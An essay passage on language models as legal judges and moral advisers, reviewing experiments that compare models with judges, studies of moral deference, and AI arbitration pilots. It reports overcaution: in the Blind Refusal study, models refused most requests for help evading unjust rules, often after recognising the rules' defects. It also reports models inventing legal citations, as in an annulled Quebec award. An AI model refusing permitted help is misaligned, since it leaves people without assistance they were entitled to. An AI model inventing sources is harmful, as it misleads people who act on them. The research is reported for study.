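Hart thought that legal rules don't settle every case. The rule "no vehicles in the park" clearly bans cars, but it may not settle whether a child can ride a toy car there. Hart believed that in such cases the law gives no answer and judges have to use their discretion.

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed. One of his main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, which a New York court decided in 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, whose valid will left him most of the estate. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, because nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that principles like this are already part of the law. He thought a judge finds the law in a hard case by looking for an interpretation that fits past statutes and decisions and also shows them in their best moral light.

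If Dworkin is right, a system with no moral concepts could tell someone the speed limit but could not reliably answer hard legal questions. It might reproduce the principle in *Riggs*, which appears in many legal texts. But when two interpretations fit the past decisions equally well, only their moral merits separate them, and the system can't work out from those decisions which is better. Hart's view is not much more favourable to such a system. Where no law settles a question, the system could not get the law wrong, but it would still need good judgement to use its discretion well.

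Easier cases also involve morality when the law uses words such as "negligent" and "reasonable". So the argument that law needs normative concepts less than ethics does is strongest where a rule settles the matter in descriptive terms.

### A war crimes appeal

The law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran ran two experiments to test how models decide when a rule and sympathy favor different outcomes. In *Judge AI* (2026, first released in 2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges.

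The appeal closely followed the real case of Momčilo Perišić, who led the Yugoslav army's general staff during the war in Bosnia. He gave substantial support to the Bosnian Serb army, which attacked Muslim civilians, and a trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting that army's crimes. The main issue on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes. Participants read the trial court's opinion, a statement of agreed facts, briefs from both sides, the tribunal's statute and one earlier appeal decision.

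Spamann and Klöhn varied two things. The earlier decision held either that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, or that it was necessary, which supported reversing it. They also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat deeply regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. A formalist should ignore this difference. Legal realists think judges are also influenced by factors outside the law, and a judge who was moved only by sympathy would decide differently in two of the four versions:

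| Defendant | Precedent | Decision by precedent | Decision by sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | Supports conviction | Uphold | Reverse |
| Horvat | Supports reversal | Reverse | Reverse |
| Vuković | Supports conviction | Uphold | Uphold |
| Vuković | Supports reversal | Reverse | Uphold |

On average, the judges gave the precedent little weight and were more likely to rule for Horvat than for Vuković. When Spamann and Klöhn repeated the experiment with law students, the students followed precedent more and sympathy less. GPT-4o behaved like the students, in that the precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Posner and Saran then tried many other models, and the results were largely the same.

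Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. According to Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy*, they told it about legal realism, urged it to consider justice beyond the law and explicitly asked it to treat sympathetic defendants differently, but it continued to follow precedent. They suggest that developers may have trained models to respect the rule of law, or that GPT-4o may have naively believed what they call the "official story", in which judges follow the law and do not make it.

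### An ordinary car accident

Critics of the first experiment pointed out that a war crimes appeal is nothing like most judges' usual work. For the second, Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used a routine dispute that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. In the dispute, a woman is severely injured in a car that her friend is driving. The court has put her pain, suffering and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000, but Nebraska law has no limit. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

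The correct answer depends on where the court is. Wyoming has a rule, which is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which a court uses the law of whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. A standard leaves more room for judgement than a rule, but Klerman and Spamann chose materials that pointed to the state where both friends lived. If the accident happened in Kansas and the friends lived in Nebraska, a Wyoming court should therefore apply Kansas law and a South Dakota court should apply Nebraska law:

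| Court | Place of accident | Home of both friends | Correct law | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | $250,000 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | $250,000 |

Each of these came in two versions, one with a more sympathetic plaintiff and one with a more sympathetic defendant. Klerman and Spamann changed details such as people's jobs (a paramedic or a drug dealer, for example) and whether someone had inherited a small house or a large estate.

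GPT-5 chose the correct law 100% of the time, under both the rule and the standard. The judges chose it 52% of the time (about 32 of the 61), barely better than chance. They did somewhat better under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that do not reason at length before answering, and the difference was slight. Later models cannot improve on a perfect score, so a more informative replication would use a case where the law is less clear.

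Other experiments suggest that models, though unaffected by sympathy, are influenced by some other things that should not matter. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models returned guilty verdicts 21% of the time and people 49%, but both were biased against White defendants. The models also judged guilt more likely when the accuser had reported the crime sooner, which made little difference to the human jurors.

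### Whether the judges were wrong

Posner and Saran follow Klerman and Spamann in defining an error as a departure from the law, but they doubt that every departure was a mistake. South Dakota's standard gives judges some discretion, and a judge might reasonably have thought that the place of the accident mattered more than where the friends lived. Wyoming's rule gives judges no such discretion, so a judge who departed from it either misapplied the law or thought something else was more important.

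Many legal realists would defend judges who depart from the law to avoid an unjust result. In a column for bankruptcy lawyers, the judge Cynthia Norton quotes a similar argument from Posner and Saran's first study. They wrote that human judges' apparent weakness is really a strength, because they can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. They added that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

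This inference is hasty, because experienced judges may be better than students overall and still be worse at ignoring irrelevant facts about a defendant. Horvat's remorse might justify a shorter sentence, but it has no bearing on whether he aided crimes during the war. If it made judges more likely to reverse his conviction, they were probably not correcting an injustice in the law.

The second experiment supports the realist defence even less. If the judges had departed from the law to spare a deserving defendant or compensate a deserving plaintiff, their decisions should have favoured the more sympathetic party, but they did not. Some judges may have had other ideas about fairness that cancelled out across the group, but confusion about an unfamiliar doctrine would also explain their rulings, which Posner and Saran describe as seeming "rather random".

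GPT-5 did badly by Holmes's standard. If these judges are typical, a lawyer predicting how one of them will rule should tell Parker that her chances are about even, not that the law is certain to apply as written. Her chances might be better after an appeal, which the experiment did not include. A model that states the law perfectly may give a misleadingly confident answer to someone who wants to know how a trial will end.

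In both experiments, a system with no concept of justice could reach the answer that counted as correct. It could do as well as GPT-5 if it could read the precedent and find out where the accident happened. The results therefore support the view that reliability is enough for legal questions of this kind. They do not show that GPT-5 lacks a concept of justice, because a judge can think a rule unjust and apply it anyway.

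### Law or justice, but not both

Testing whether a model can take account of justice requires cases in which justice and the legal rule conflict. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) ran six such experiments, comprising about 50,000 decisions, and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

The people balanced law against equity, the practice of softening a legal rule where applying it strictly would be unjust, but the models did not. The models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected the people but had little effect on the models.

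Suppose the law gives tenants 30 days after moving out to claim back a deposit. A tenant is unconscious in hospital for all 30 days and files her claim on the 31st. The landlord admits that he owes her the money, and the delay has cost him nothing. Balancing here means weighing the rule, which requires rejecting the claim, against what the tenant deserves, which calls for allowing it.

Suppose instead that the tenant forgot and filed eight months late, and that the landlord has thrown away photographs showing damage to the flat. The deadline exists partly to protect landlords from this situation. Even someone who wants only to do justice should give it some weight, because it would be unfair to penalise the landlord for relying on it. A judge who balances the considerations might allow the first claim and reject the second. A model that behaved as Katz and Zamir describe would tend to reject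 both when told to follow the law. When told to do justice, it might allow both, unless it treated the loss of the photographs as itself a reason why allowing the second claim would be unfair.

The second half of Katz and Zamir's finding is therefore at least as important as the first. Formalism is a respectable theory of judging, but existing rules have some weight in most theories of justice, because people plan around rules and because treating like cases alike is itself part of justice.

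The models also varied much less than people did. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and again their sentences differed significantly less than those of 123 retired judges. Defendants have good reason to want this consistency, since nobody should serve two extra years because of which judge was free that day. But if every court used the same model and it was too harsh on late claims, no tenant would have a chance of getting a more lenient judge.

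### A missing concept or an obedient model

The models might have ignored justice because they have no adequate concept of it, or because Katz and Zamir had told them to follow the law. The second explanation is natural, since developers train models to follow instructions. A person told to decide according to law may assume this includes the usual exceptions for hardship, while a model may take the instruction literally.

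Asking the models for justice instead of law changed their decisions systematically, so they must at least associate the two words with different considerations. This also counts against the simplest version of the missing-concept explanation, in which nothing in a model distinguishes what is just from what is legal. Katz and Zamir also made the models somewhat less formalist by asking them to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what judges would decide, though the models stayed far more rigid than people.

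But obedience does not explain why models fail to balance considerations when asked to. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas. In the basic version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Under some instructions, the models had to decide on utilitarian grounds, by the number of lives saved. Under others, they had to decide on deontological grounds, which forbid trading one life for another, or balance the two.

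GPT-4 gave strongly utilitarian answers and essentially ignored the instruction to decide on deontological grounds. The later o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance deontological and utilitarian concerns. Engel and colleagues consider this a problem for legal uses because countries resolve the conflict between these concerns differently. Germany's constitutional court, for example, struck down a provision that allowed the government to shoot down a hijacked aircraft to prevent an attack. A model that always chose to save the most lives would give the wrong answer about German law, even if a utilitarian would endorse that answer.

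Research on contracts also suggests that instructions to follow the law don't fully explain why language models apply it strictly. *AI and the Law*, a page about Katz's research, reports that people sometimes waive their rights, or even share a loss, when the other party to a contract faces genuine hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and it treated strict enforcement as both what the law required and what ought to happen.

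Models differ greatly, though. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* analyses 158,388 decisions by five AI systems about whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal, when damages would fully compensate the other party. Holmes's bad man would break it. In the baseline version, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. Differences this large cannot come from something that all language models lack. They probably come from how each developer trained its models, although the advice alone does not show which part of the training caused them.

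Together, these results are more evidence of difficulty weighing considerations than of a complete lack of normative concepts. Earlier experiments on moral dilemmas suggested the same, since models identified the relevant considerations much more consistently than they weighed them. Most of the legal results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and a better test would use current ones. Researchers could tell a model to apply the 30-day deadline unless doing so would be seriously unjust, then vary how late the tenant was, why, and how much the delay harmed the landlord. If the model changed its verdict at sensible points, it was probably formalistic earlier because it was following instructions.

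### Rules that do not deserve obedience

Some rules are so unjust that the question is whether anyone should obey them, rather than how to balance them against fairness. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote requests for help with evading rules and sent them to 18 configurations of models from seven families. In some requests, whoever imposed the rule had no authority to do so. In others, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. For example, a user might want to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families, or a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively. Other requests concerned fair and legitimate rules, for comparison.

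The models declined to help in 75.4% of 19,430 responses about rules that did not deserve obedience. They helped in the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of requests to evade fair rules, so they were somewhat sensitive to the difference. Many requests called for information that could be dangerous for other reasons, but the models still declined 59.6% of the other requests.

Of the responses about defective rules, 57.5% included reasoning about whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, compared with 4.5% for fair rules. Among the refusals to help with defective rules, the share was 56.5%, so about 43% of all responses about these rules included such reasoning and still refused, while about 33% refused without it. The 33% figure may be too low, because GPT-5.4, which classified the responses, found such reasoning more often than human reviewers did.

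The developers' models behaved very differently:

| Models | Helped with defective rules | Helped with fair rules |
|---|---|---|
| All configurations | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family | 7.7% to 10.8% | Almost never |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 58.0% | 33.5% |

Grok 4 was generally more permissive but no better at telling good rules from bad. Claude and Gemini performed best and most consistently discussed whether a rule was legitimate, but no model often helped users get around defective rules while very rarely helping them get around fair ones.

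Lazar attributes blind refusal to post-training, not to a limit on the models' capabilities. For GPT, he blames OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave, which he thinks makes them defer to authority. This explanation fits the differences between developers and the fact that models often recognise a rule's defects and refuse anyway. But neither study compared the same model before and after post-training, which would be a more direct test.

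A refusal can also be a sound answer. Pattison and colleagues counted a response as declining if it did not enable the user to do what they had asked, even if it offered sympathy or suggested a legal alternative. If a model tells a mother that her landlord's policy is unjust and explains how to challenge it, she has a sound answer about the policy, though not the help she wanted. Responses that treat every rule as binding are worse, because they leave out the most important consideration. How often models recognise that a rule is defective is better evidence of whether they have normative concepts than how often they help.

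### Invented citations

Models also make legal mistakes that have nothing to do with justice, the best known being inventing sources. Citations follow a regular pattern of names, dates and page numbers, so a model can easily produce a convincing citation for a case that never happened. Someone with an excellent sense of justice could make the same mistake by misremembering a case. But an answer that rests on a non-existent precedent is unsupported, even if its verdict is correct.

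In 2024, Dahl and colleagues reported that models gave false or invented information in response to 58% to 88% of legal queries. Later models did better. In February 2025, the law firm Linklaters published *UK – The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, which marked answers to questions about English law out of ten. OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4 and Gemini 2.0 scored 6.0, compared with 4.4 for the best model in October 2023. Scores improved partly because citations were more accurate. Linklaters still advised against using the models for English law advice without expert supervision, because they were sometimes wrong and lacked nuance.

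Posner and Saran found no invented material in GPT-5's decisions about the car accident. But Klerman and Spamann's materials included the full text of every case and statute that the parties cited, so GPT-5 did not have to recall them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot will invent a case when someone types in a question without supplying the sources.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said courts were receiving more and more filings with fabricated citations. CTech's *Court ruling under scrutiny after AI-linked legal citations found to be inaccurate* describes a similar problem in an Israeli small claims ruling, which contained fabricated or distorted quotations from legislation, possibly because a court registrar had used AI to draft it. Far more people now use language models,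 so the increase in such filings does not mean that models invent sources more often than before. Readers who think to check can also find out whether a case exists much more easily than whether a moral verdict is right.

### Unstable readings of legal texts

A model can also cite a real law but interpret it inconsistently. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 a set of invented legal disputes and asked which of two parties should win. They repeated each question word for word, with the setting that controls randomness in word choice at zero. Some models still gave inconsistent answers to as many as 50% of the questions. Waldon and colleagues (2025) found that slight changes in the wording of legal questions often led to markedly different answers.

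GPT-5's perfect consistency in 2026 may not be as great an improvement as it seems, because the tasks were different. Klerman and Spamann designed the car accident case so that the law supported one answer in each version. When the arguments on both sides are about equally strong, even a model that can state the law correctly may give inconsistent answers.

Instability is a particular problem for a proposal that the US judge Kevin Newsom made in 2024. His court had to decide whether an insurance policy covering "landscaping" applied to a man who had installed an in-ground trampoline. Newsom suggested that judges might consult language models about the ordinary meaning of such words, because the models have learned from so much everyday language. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes two ways to do this. A judge could ask a model what percentage of the public would call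 a bicycle a vehicle, or measure how close the vectors for "bicycle" and "vehicle" are. The results of both methods correlate with a survey in which 2,800 English speakers said which objects were vehicles.

Critics of the proposal point out that nobody outside the developers knows exactly what text the models learned from, and that post-training may make the models less representative of ordinary speakers. Pruss and Allen set these doubts aside and assume that a model could predict ordinary usage very accurately. They argue that applying a legal term would still require normative judgments about how broadly to read it, how much the context matters and what harm the rule is meant to prevent. A judge who knows that nearly everyone would call an ambulance a vehicle must still decide whether a ban on vehicles in a park should keep an ambulance from reaching someone who has collapsed there.

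## Language models as advisers

People can use a language model's answer in three ways. They can treat it as information, weighing its points and making up their own minds. They can defer to it, believing its verdict because the model gave it. Or they can let the model decide, so that its output takes effect without anyone forming their own judgement. The woman with the concert ticket uses the reply as information if it reminds her how little time her sister has, and she defers if she stays at home only because the chatbot told her to. A model decides if, for example, a company lets it reject employees' leave requests.

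People who disagree about whether models' answers are sound can mostly agree about using those answers as information. Even if a chatbot's words have no literal meaning, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, a reader can still consider the claim she reads into them. Deferring to a model is harder to justify. On the reliability view, it is reasonable only for the kinds of question that the model answers well. Sceptics who think that models respond to approval expect them to answer badly where approval and morality diverge. Those who think models have moral concepts must still show that the models apply them well, since people with moral concepts often give bad advice. Whether a model should make the decision is partly a separate question, because someone can think its verdicts are sound and still object to letting it decide.

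### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

To rely on moral testimony is to believe that something is right or wrong because someone else says so. Many philosophers think this is problematic even when the testimony is true, because the hearer can gain the belief without understanding why it is true, as Eleanor did when she took Mary's word about eating meat. If the woman with the ticket stays at home only because the chatbot told her to, she does the right thing without responding to her sister's need.

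Deferring to an adviser can be the responsible choice, even for someone who doesn't understand the advice. A care worker on her first night shift, for example, might think of crushing a sleeping tablet into the yoghurt of a confused resident who has refused it. An experienced nurse tells her on the phone that this would be wrong. The worker can't see why, since the resident would sleep better. If she acted only on what she understood herself, the resident would suffer for her mistake. She can follow the nurse's advice tonight and ask for an explanation in the morning. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that advice from artificial moral advisers can also improve people under certain conditions, though they take seriously the risk that it will deskill them.

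If the care worker had asked a chatbot, its lack of moral understanding would not have made her own any worse. Students learn why things are so from textbooks, which understand nothing. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) writes that some AI systems already serve as authorities, and he counts this against theories that require an authority to have beliefs.

The adviser's lack of understanding matters more when the worker asks a second question. The nurse can tell her whether the same applies to a heart drug that the resident needs to survive. An adviser with only a stock of correct verdicts would probably fail here, and the worker would have no warning, because its first answer was as good as the nurse's. If a model handles such questions well, its lack of understanding creates no further problem for the worker's belief. However good its advice, though, a chatbot is not answerable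 for what it tells the worker to do, as the nurse is.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Lange compares two policies for a user who is willing to defer to a system that is demonstrably more reliable than she is. Under what he calls AI preemptionism, the system's output replaces her own reasons. Under the total evidence view, she adds it to them as another reason, usually a weighty one.

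The main argument for replacement is based on the system's track record. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of yes-or-no questions of some kind correctly, the woman with the ticket answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree 34% of the time, and the chatbot will be right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. She would be right 90% of the time overall if she always followed the chatbot, but only 80% if she followed her own view in a random half of the disagreements.

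Combining reasons need not mean settling on a view halfway between two verdicts, however. On the same figures, the chatbot's verdict is about 95% likely to be right when she agrees with it and 79% likely when she doesn't. She should accept it either way, but if she ignores her own view she will be 90% confident in both cases and won't notice that their disagreement is a reason for more doubt. Her reasons are also better on some occasions than on others. Suppose she has just spoken to her sister, and her judgement after such conversations is right 95% of the time. If she started with no leaning either way and the chatbot disagrees with her, the odds favour her own view by 19 to 9, which makes it about 68% likely to be right.

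Lange prefers the total evidence view. He thinks that users of a system with a good record are tempted to assume it has already considered whatever they know, and that AI systems lack the hesitation and visible lapses that reveal a human expert's mistakes. A user who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict also has nothing left to reason with. This last point applies less to chatbots, which give reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

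His rule is to defer by default but to withhold or reconsider deference on any of four grounds. His own examples come from medicine and finance, but the grounds carry over to the concert ticket:

- **The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.** Researchers tested the chatbot on everyday promises, but hers was a religious vow.
- **There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.** The chatbot answers "no" when she asks whether she should go, and "no" again when she asks whether she should stay.
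- **A comparably reliable authority disagrees.** Her aunt, whose advice about the family has been just as good, thinks she should go.
- **She has a reason that the system probably did not consider.** Her sister has just sent a message to say that the children would rather spend Saturday with their grandmother.

In the last case, she can tell the chatbot about the message and ask again, or weigh the new fact herself.

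Under Lange's rule, the user defers unless one of the four grounds applies, so the rule is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. Unlike preemptionism, it requires her to keep looking for exceptions. But Lange thinks few current systems qualify for this deference. They would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks on that accuracy, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Systems that answer hard moral questions don't meet the first requirement, because nobody has an uncontroversial way to check their verdicts. A chatbot's answer to such a question is therefore at most one reason among others. Systems for narrow legal questions could meet the standard sooner.

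### How people respond to moral advice

Lange's rule asks a lot of users, and there is evidence that people take moral advice much less carefully. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. They analysed the answers of 1,269 people recruited online, each of whom had first read a piece of advice. The advice was for or against sacrificing one person to save five, and came with or without an argument. Krügel and colleagues attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor", though ChatGPT had written all of it. The table gives the share of people who then judged that pushing the stranger was right:

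| Stated source | Argument included? | After advice for the sacrifice | After advice against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Opposite advice produced differences of 43 to 59 percentage points. Neither the argument nor the stated source made a statistically significant difference. Among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had read an argument rated the advice more plausible (4.3 against 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6), so they had apparently noticed the argument. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find such dilemmas distressing, accept any advice as a way out, and rationalise their choice afterwards.

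The experiment used only one dilemma, chosen because advice on it had been unusually influential in an earlier study. No group judged the case without advice, so the figures do not show how far anyone moved from their initial view. The experiment took place in May 2023 with answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, and later versions declined to take a side. But the result concerns readers more than the model, so it is probably less outdated than most findings from that time. People's ability to judge a moral answer by its reasons looked like a promising safeguard earlier, but the result suggests that they may not bother to use it in a hard case.

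Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found that people do care about reasons when choosing an adviser. Their 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read three chatbots' replies to each of eight everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has to choose between a promotion and more time with their children. For a participant who valued caring for family above achievement, the replies would be of these kinds:

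| What matches the participant's values | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and reason | Keep the family time | Being there is how you care for your children |
| Verdict only | Keep the family time | You stay free for a bigger offer later |
| Reason only | Take the promotion | The money will help you care for your children |

When asked which chatbot they would consult, participants chose the one that shared their reasons but not their verdict 40% of the time. This was 8 percentage points more often than the one that shared both, and 10 points more often than the one that shared only their verdict. They may have wanted an adviser who shared their values but challenged their conclusion. However, Park and colleagues inferred each participant's preferred verdict from the questionnaire, so some participants may actually have wanted the promotion. The preference is also modest, since random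 choice would give each chatbot 33%.

The preference weakened when participants considered using the same chatbots for new tasks. The chatbot that matched both gained 12.9 points relative to the one that matched only their reasons, and participants did not consistently favour any chatbot. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about giving advice and 38% of choices about acting on their behalf. Many people who would ask a chatbot for advice would therefore not let it act for them, even when it shared their values.

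### Handing over the decision

Semler gives a reason for that reluctance that would hold even if the model made no mistakes. She imagines Camilla, an executive who must fire one of two employees. The choice is difficult but has a correct answer. Camilla has no time to work it out, and company policy lets her delegate. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager or use an AI system. Semler stipulates that the assistant manager and the AI system would both choose correctly and give good reasons.

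She thinks that Camilla would still do wrong by using the AI system. The assistant's choice is a moral action, which others can judge right or wrong. Since the AI system is not a moral agent, its choice is mere behaviour, like the wind knocking someone over. If an angry passer-by pushes a man over, the man can demand an apology or compensation, but he would have no such claim against the wind. If Fabiana loses her job and thinks the choice was mistaken, she can accuse the assistant of wronging her, whereas the AI system can only have harmed her.

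Semler argues that if nothing can violate Fabiana's right to a fair decision, nothing can respect it either. This is her objection to the idea that it is better for Fabiana to be harmed without also being wronged. She compares the situation to that of someone who avoids breaking promises by never making any, and so deprives everyone of the value of promises. Semler also worries that people who delegate most of their moral decisions will lose practice in making them and become more isolated from one another.

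An obvious objection is that Fabiana can still blame Camilla. Semler answers that Camilla is responsible for outsourcing the decision, but Fabiana is complaining about being fired. This reply is the weakest step in the argument. If a university rejects an applicant because its formula misread her grades, she can complain that the university rejected her unfairly, not just that it used a formula. Similarly, if Camilla adopts the system's choice and signs the letter, it is natural to say that she fired Fabiana and owes her a justification. But Camilla has to be able to give one. In Semler's view, someone who commits in advance to following an output does not make the decision herself, and a signature alone would not change that.

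Semler allows exceptions. People may delegate when little is at stake, as with scheduling meetings, or when the person affected waives her claim to a human decision. Delegation may also be better in some tragic cases, where every option leaves the decision-maker morally tainted.

### Conflicts of value and personalised advisers

Queloz argues that people cannot hand over some decisions even to an excellent adviser. When two values conflict and have no common measure, he thinks the person who will act must judge which matters more in the situation. He distinguishes two questions that people express as "What should I do?" The first is which action the relevant considerations support, and an adviser can answer it. The second remains open after the adviser has answered the first. If the woman with the ticket is told that keeping the promise is the thing to do, she must still conclude for herself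 that she should keep it. On his view, a model's answer can at most be advice for her to consider.

The same is true of advice from a friend, so this is not an objection to language models in particular. Queloz's point about importance is stronger, particularly for choices such as a career, where the right answer depends partly on what matters most to the person choosing. It is weaker in Camilla's case, because which employee should go does not depend on what Camilla cares about most, and Fabiana could fairly complain if it did.

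Developers could try to build the user's own values into the adviser. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model on what someone has written, so that it can infer her values and make them explicit. *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (Leuenberger, 2025) opposes such systems and argues, like Queloz, that deliberation is personal.

Personalisation might be a problem in the concert ticket case. Ten years of the woman's messages may reveal that she always puts her family first, and a model trained on them would tell her to stay at home. But she may be trying to decide whether to go on living like that, and her past choices cannot settle that question. A personalised model might do better to point out the pattern and ask whether she is happy with it. An adviser modelled on a prejudiced person would also tend to share that person's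 prejudices. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, agrees that his argument counts against personalisation, but replies that it shows general-purpose advisers are limited too.

### People with no better option

Semler compares an AI system with a competent assistant who has time to decide, but many people have no such assistant. In *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Feiner quotes Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who went on to lead the American Arbitration Association. McCormack says that most small and medium-sized American businesses cannot afford any legal help, and that a single dispute can ruin them. In *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, Robbie (2026) reports that an AI-powered law firm won a case for a client who paid less than $1,000, with no lawyer overseeing the work before trial. One win is little evidence of the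 firm's reliability, but it shows that such help can be cheap.

A builder whose customer refuses to pay may not be able to afford to pursue the claim. If no one decides the dispute, the customer keeps the money and nobody respects the builder's right to it. Semler's exception for waivers would let the builder accept an AI's decision, though his consent means less if the only alternative is no decision. In a 2022 study that Feiner describes, participants thought hearings before human judges were fairer than hearings before AI judges, but they thought speaking before an AI judge was fairer than not being able to speak at all.

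The same reply works against Queloz. A person may have to judge for herself what matters most, but she judges better if an adviser has told her what is at stake. Late at night, a chatbot may be the only adviser available.

Still, governments could help people without lawyers by appointing more judges or paying for more legal aid, and cheap AI might reduce the pressure on them to do so. People without lawyers are also the least able to spot an invented precedent in an AI's answer.

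### An AI arbitrator and an AI clerk

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute accept the decision of a private arbitrator instead of going to court. Dominic Sinnott of the law firm Gowling WLG reports that the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. It handled only construction disputes that the arbitrator could settle from documents, and both parties had to opt in. According to another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025), the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. Feiner describes the procedure:

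1. Both sides submit their positions and documents.
2. The system, which runs on OpenAI's models, summarises the claims, the timeline and the main issues, and each side can correct it.
3. A human arbitrator reads the material and approves or edits each issue.
4. The system analyses the issues, and the arbitrator comments on its analysis.
5. The system drafts an award with reasons, which the arbitrator can change before signing.

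The association projected that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75 and cost at least 35% less. In April 2026, the law firm Dechert reported plans to extend the system to other kinds of dispute later that year.

The association also says that human arbitrators are about as likely to disagree with the system as with one another. But in the procedure above, the arbitrator works from the system's summaries and sees its analysis before deciding, which may make agreement more likely. The comparison would be good evidence if the arbitrators had reached their own decisions first.

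A Quebec case, unconnected with the American system, shows what can happen when review fails. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes an award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026 because the arbitrator had delegated his core decision-making to the tool, but it did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* adds that the court annulled the award because of how the arbitrator had reached it, and that an error of law would not have been enough. The court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). They had to begin again more than eight months after the original award.

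Courts are also testing AI for clerks' work. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot in February 2026 of Learned Hand's AI tool, which can draft orders and write research memos. Riverside County is testing it too. Judges have used it mainly in civil cases, but documents CalMatters obtained indicate that the courts might extend it to criminal cases. People may not know that a court has used the tool in their case.

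The judge still makes the ruling, and Learned Hand's founder calls the tool a "judicial sous chef". But KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, fears a draft ruling could sway judges before they do their own analysis. Krügel and colleagues' experiment gives his worry some support, though judges with a case file may well resist advice better than people taking a five-minute online survey.

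It is also unclear how a judge would be held accountable for relying on the tool too much. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) reports a ruling that judicial immunity, which protects judges from lawsuits over their decisions, covered a judge accused of doing so. Someone who loses because of such an error can usually appeal, but may be unable to sue the judge. Semler's contrast between human and AI decisions is therefore less sharp in court than in Camilla's company, because the losing party can say that the judge wronged her but may get no compensation.

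### Conditions for relying on a model

Models are most useful for questions where someone would notice a mistake. These include legal questions that a clear rule settles, if the user supplies the rule or can look it up. On moral questions, models are more useful for finding considerations than for deciding close cases, because they find considerations more consistently than they weigh them. When someone could lose her job or her liberty because of a decision, a person who can justify the decision should make it.

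Developers and institutions should test a model on the questions its users will ask, including the hard ones, and report the results separately for each kind of question. The tests should vary the wording and the morally relevant facts. A court should also include cases in which applying a legal rule would produce an injustice, since Katz and Zamir found that models tended to follow either law or justice without balancing the two. When the developer replaces the model, the institution needs to run the tests again.

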